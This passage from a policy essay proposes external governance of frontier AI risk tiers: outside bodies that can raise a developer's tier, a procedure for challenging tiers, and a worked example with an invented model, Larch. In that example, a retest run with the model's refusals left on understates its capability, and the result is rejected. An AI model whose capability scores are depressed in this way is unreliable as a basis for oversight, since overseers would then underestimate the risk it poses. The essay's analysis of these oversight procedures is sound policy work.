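- The developer changed the threshold or its baseline.
- The earlier assessment contained a mistake.
- The tier stayed the same, but its safeguards changed.

The last reason has no equivalent on the Red List, but it would cover changes like Anthropic's narrower security standard.

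Companies would choose which reasons to give for their own changes, and could describe a weaker rule as a clarification. The distinction between clarifications and substantive changes can also be unclear. In its log, Anthropic calls the April 2026 changes "mostly clarificatory", but also says that the new definition of the automated-research threshold involved some substantive changes.

A developer that rewrites a threshold should publish the tiers of its last three models under both the old and new wording, so that readers can judge the change more easily. Researchers do something similar when they correct past Red List categories to find the real trend. If each model's tier stayed the same, readers would have some evidence that the change was minor. This would take little extra work because the developer already has the test results, though it may have to withhold some details.

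### Let an outside body overrule the developer

In nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they stay within the limit. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan call current AI practice an inversion of this, because developers set the limits and governments can test a model only if its developer gives them access.

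US nuclear regulators, for example, require operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that limit, 100 reactors would have about one case of core damage a century. The French limit is ten times stricter. Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe nearly as well as the risk of core damage, so an AI regulator would have to rely mostly on capability thresholds, though it could still choose them itself.

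Anthropic supports part of this idea. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Its own policy doesn't go that far. It requires outside review when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision.

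The US government has taken a step towards outside review. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the government can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

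In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, although it was still unclear which models it covered. Outsiders can't use secret thresholds to compare companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

A regulator might be slow, lack experts or come under political pressure. Caputo and colleagues believe that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, but acknowledge that companies have most of the technical expertise and that regulators can become too close to them. A procedure like this would use the companies' knowledge without giving them the final word:

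1. The outside body publishes the thresholds, test conditions and cut-offs in advance, after consulting developers and the public.
2. The developer tests its model and proposes a tier for each domain.
3. The body has 30 days to accept the tier or raise it. If it does neither, the developer's proposal stands.
4. A higher tier takes effect immediately, even if the developer appeals.
5. Only the body can approve a move to a lower tier.

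The 30-day limit would prevent a slow regulator from blocking a model indefinitely, but an understaffed one might let dangerous models through. The body should therefore concentrate on untested models and those near a threshold, much as the EU limits most harmonised classifications to pesticides and the worst chemical hazards. It would also need money that doesn't depend on the companies it reviews, and enough access and time to test their models. Behrens and Özcan mention an outside team that didn't have enough time to finish testing OpenAI's o1 model.

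### Allow outsiders to challenge a tier

A right of challenge would be most useful when someone finds, after a model's release, a tool or method that makes the model much more capable than its tests suggested.

Companies could file petitions just to delay their rivals, and campaigners could file them against every model. An AI body could limit this problem as IUCN does, by accepting only arguments based on the criteria and refusing repeat petitions that contain no new information. It could also keep the existing tier in force until it decides. It would need to let researchers submit dangerous details in confidence and leave those details out of its published reasons.

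If the procedure were as slow as IUCN's, the disputed model could be out of use before the ruling. An AI body could reject unsuitable challenges within two weeks and rule on the others within 60 days. If a challenger showed that the model had probably crossed a threshold, the body could apply the higher tier's safeguards before the final ruling. At IUCN, the people who wrote the thresholds also rule on challenges, but an AI body should give these jobs to different people.

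Without an outside body, the developer would judge complaints against itself. It could still promise to answer complaints publicly, with reasons, within 60 days, which would be better than nothing.

### Larch, an invented model

Suppose a developer wants to release Larch, an invented model with invented results, under the rules above. The threshold for High is solving 50 per cent of the test tasks, with ten attempts at each. A tier is ruled out if there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the model belongs in it.

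| Domain | Test result | 90% range | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 92 of 200 tasks (46%) | 40% to 52% | High; "below High" is also plausible |
| Biology | Not tested | Unknown | Insufficient evidence, with High safeguards |
| Automated research | 24 of 200 tasks (12%) | 8% to 16% | Tested, below High |

The developer proposes to rate Larch below High in cybersecurity because its measured success rate is 46 per cent, which is below the threshold of 50 per cent. But there is about a 13 per cent chance that its true success rate is above 50 per cent, even without allowing for better tools. The outside body therefore raises Larch to High with immediate effect.

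Nobody has tested Larch in biology because a trial with novices would take several months. The developer can still release the model, but has to filter dangerous biology requests and protect the weights as if Larch were in the High tier. The developer has six months to produce test results.

Four months later, the developer asks for a lower cybersecurity tier. It has given Larch more safety training, and the new version solves only 78 of 200 fresh tasks (39 per cent). Taken at face value, this result would mean there is less than a 0.1 per cent chance that the true rate is above 50 per cent.

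The records show that Larch refused 30 of the tasks. It solved 78 of the 170 it attempted (46 per cent), so it seems to be as capable as before. The test conditions require refusals to be turned off, so the body rejects the result and asks for another test. This time Larch solves 94 out of 200.

Combining the two valid tests gives 186 out of 400, or 46.5 per cent, so the chance that the true rate is above 50 per cent is now about 8 per cent. This would have kept Larch out of High at the start, but suppose a model can leave a tier only if that chance is below 5 per cent. Larch then stays in High, and the body records that better tests changed the estimate without changing the tier.

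The developer might reasonably complain that Larch would be in a lower tier if it had run all 400 tasks before release. This is a drawback of making downward moves harder, but it also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly at the start. If the developer ran another 400 tasks with the same success rate, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. The developer could then move Larch down if the second assessment came at least three months after the first.

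Under many current frameworks, the developer would make all of these decisions itself:

| Decision | Adapted rules | What a developer could do now |
|---|---|---|
| First cybersecurity result | High, with the range published | Report 46% as below the threshold |
| No biology tests | Insufficient evidence, with High safeguards | Leave Larch without a biology tier |
| Score of 39% after safety training | Rejected because refusals were on | Accept the score and lower the tier |

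A careful developer might reach the stricter result voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Some laws and codes also limit what a developer can leave untested. But the adapted rules would require a less careful company to reach the same result from the same evidence.

The stricter result would usually be a false alarm. Out of 100 models with Larch's first cybersecurity result, about 87 would be below the threshold, and their safeguards would block some useful security work for months. The other 13 would be dangerous models that a developer could otherwise release without High safeguards. Whether the stricter result is worth the blocked work depends on how much harm those 13 could do, which the test scores don't measure.
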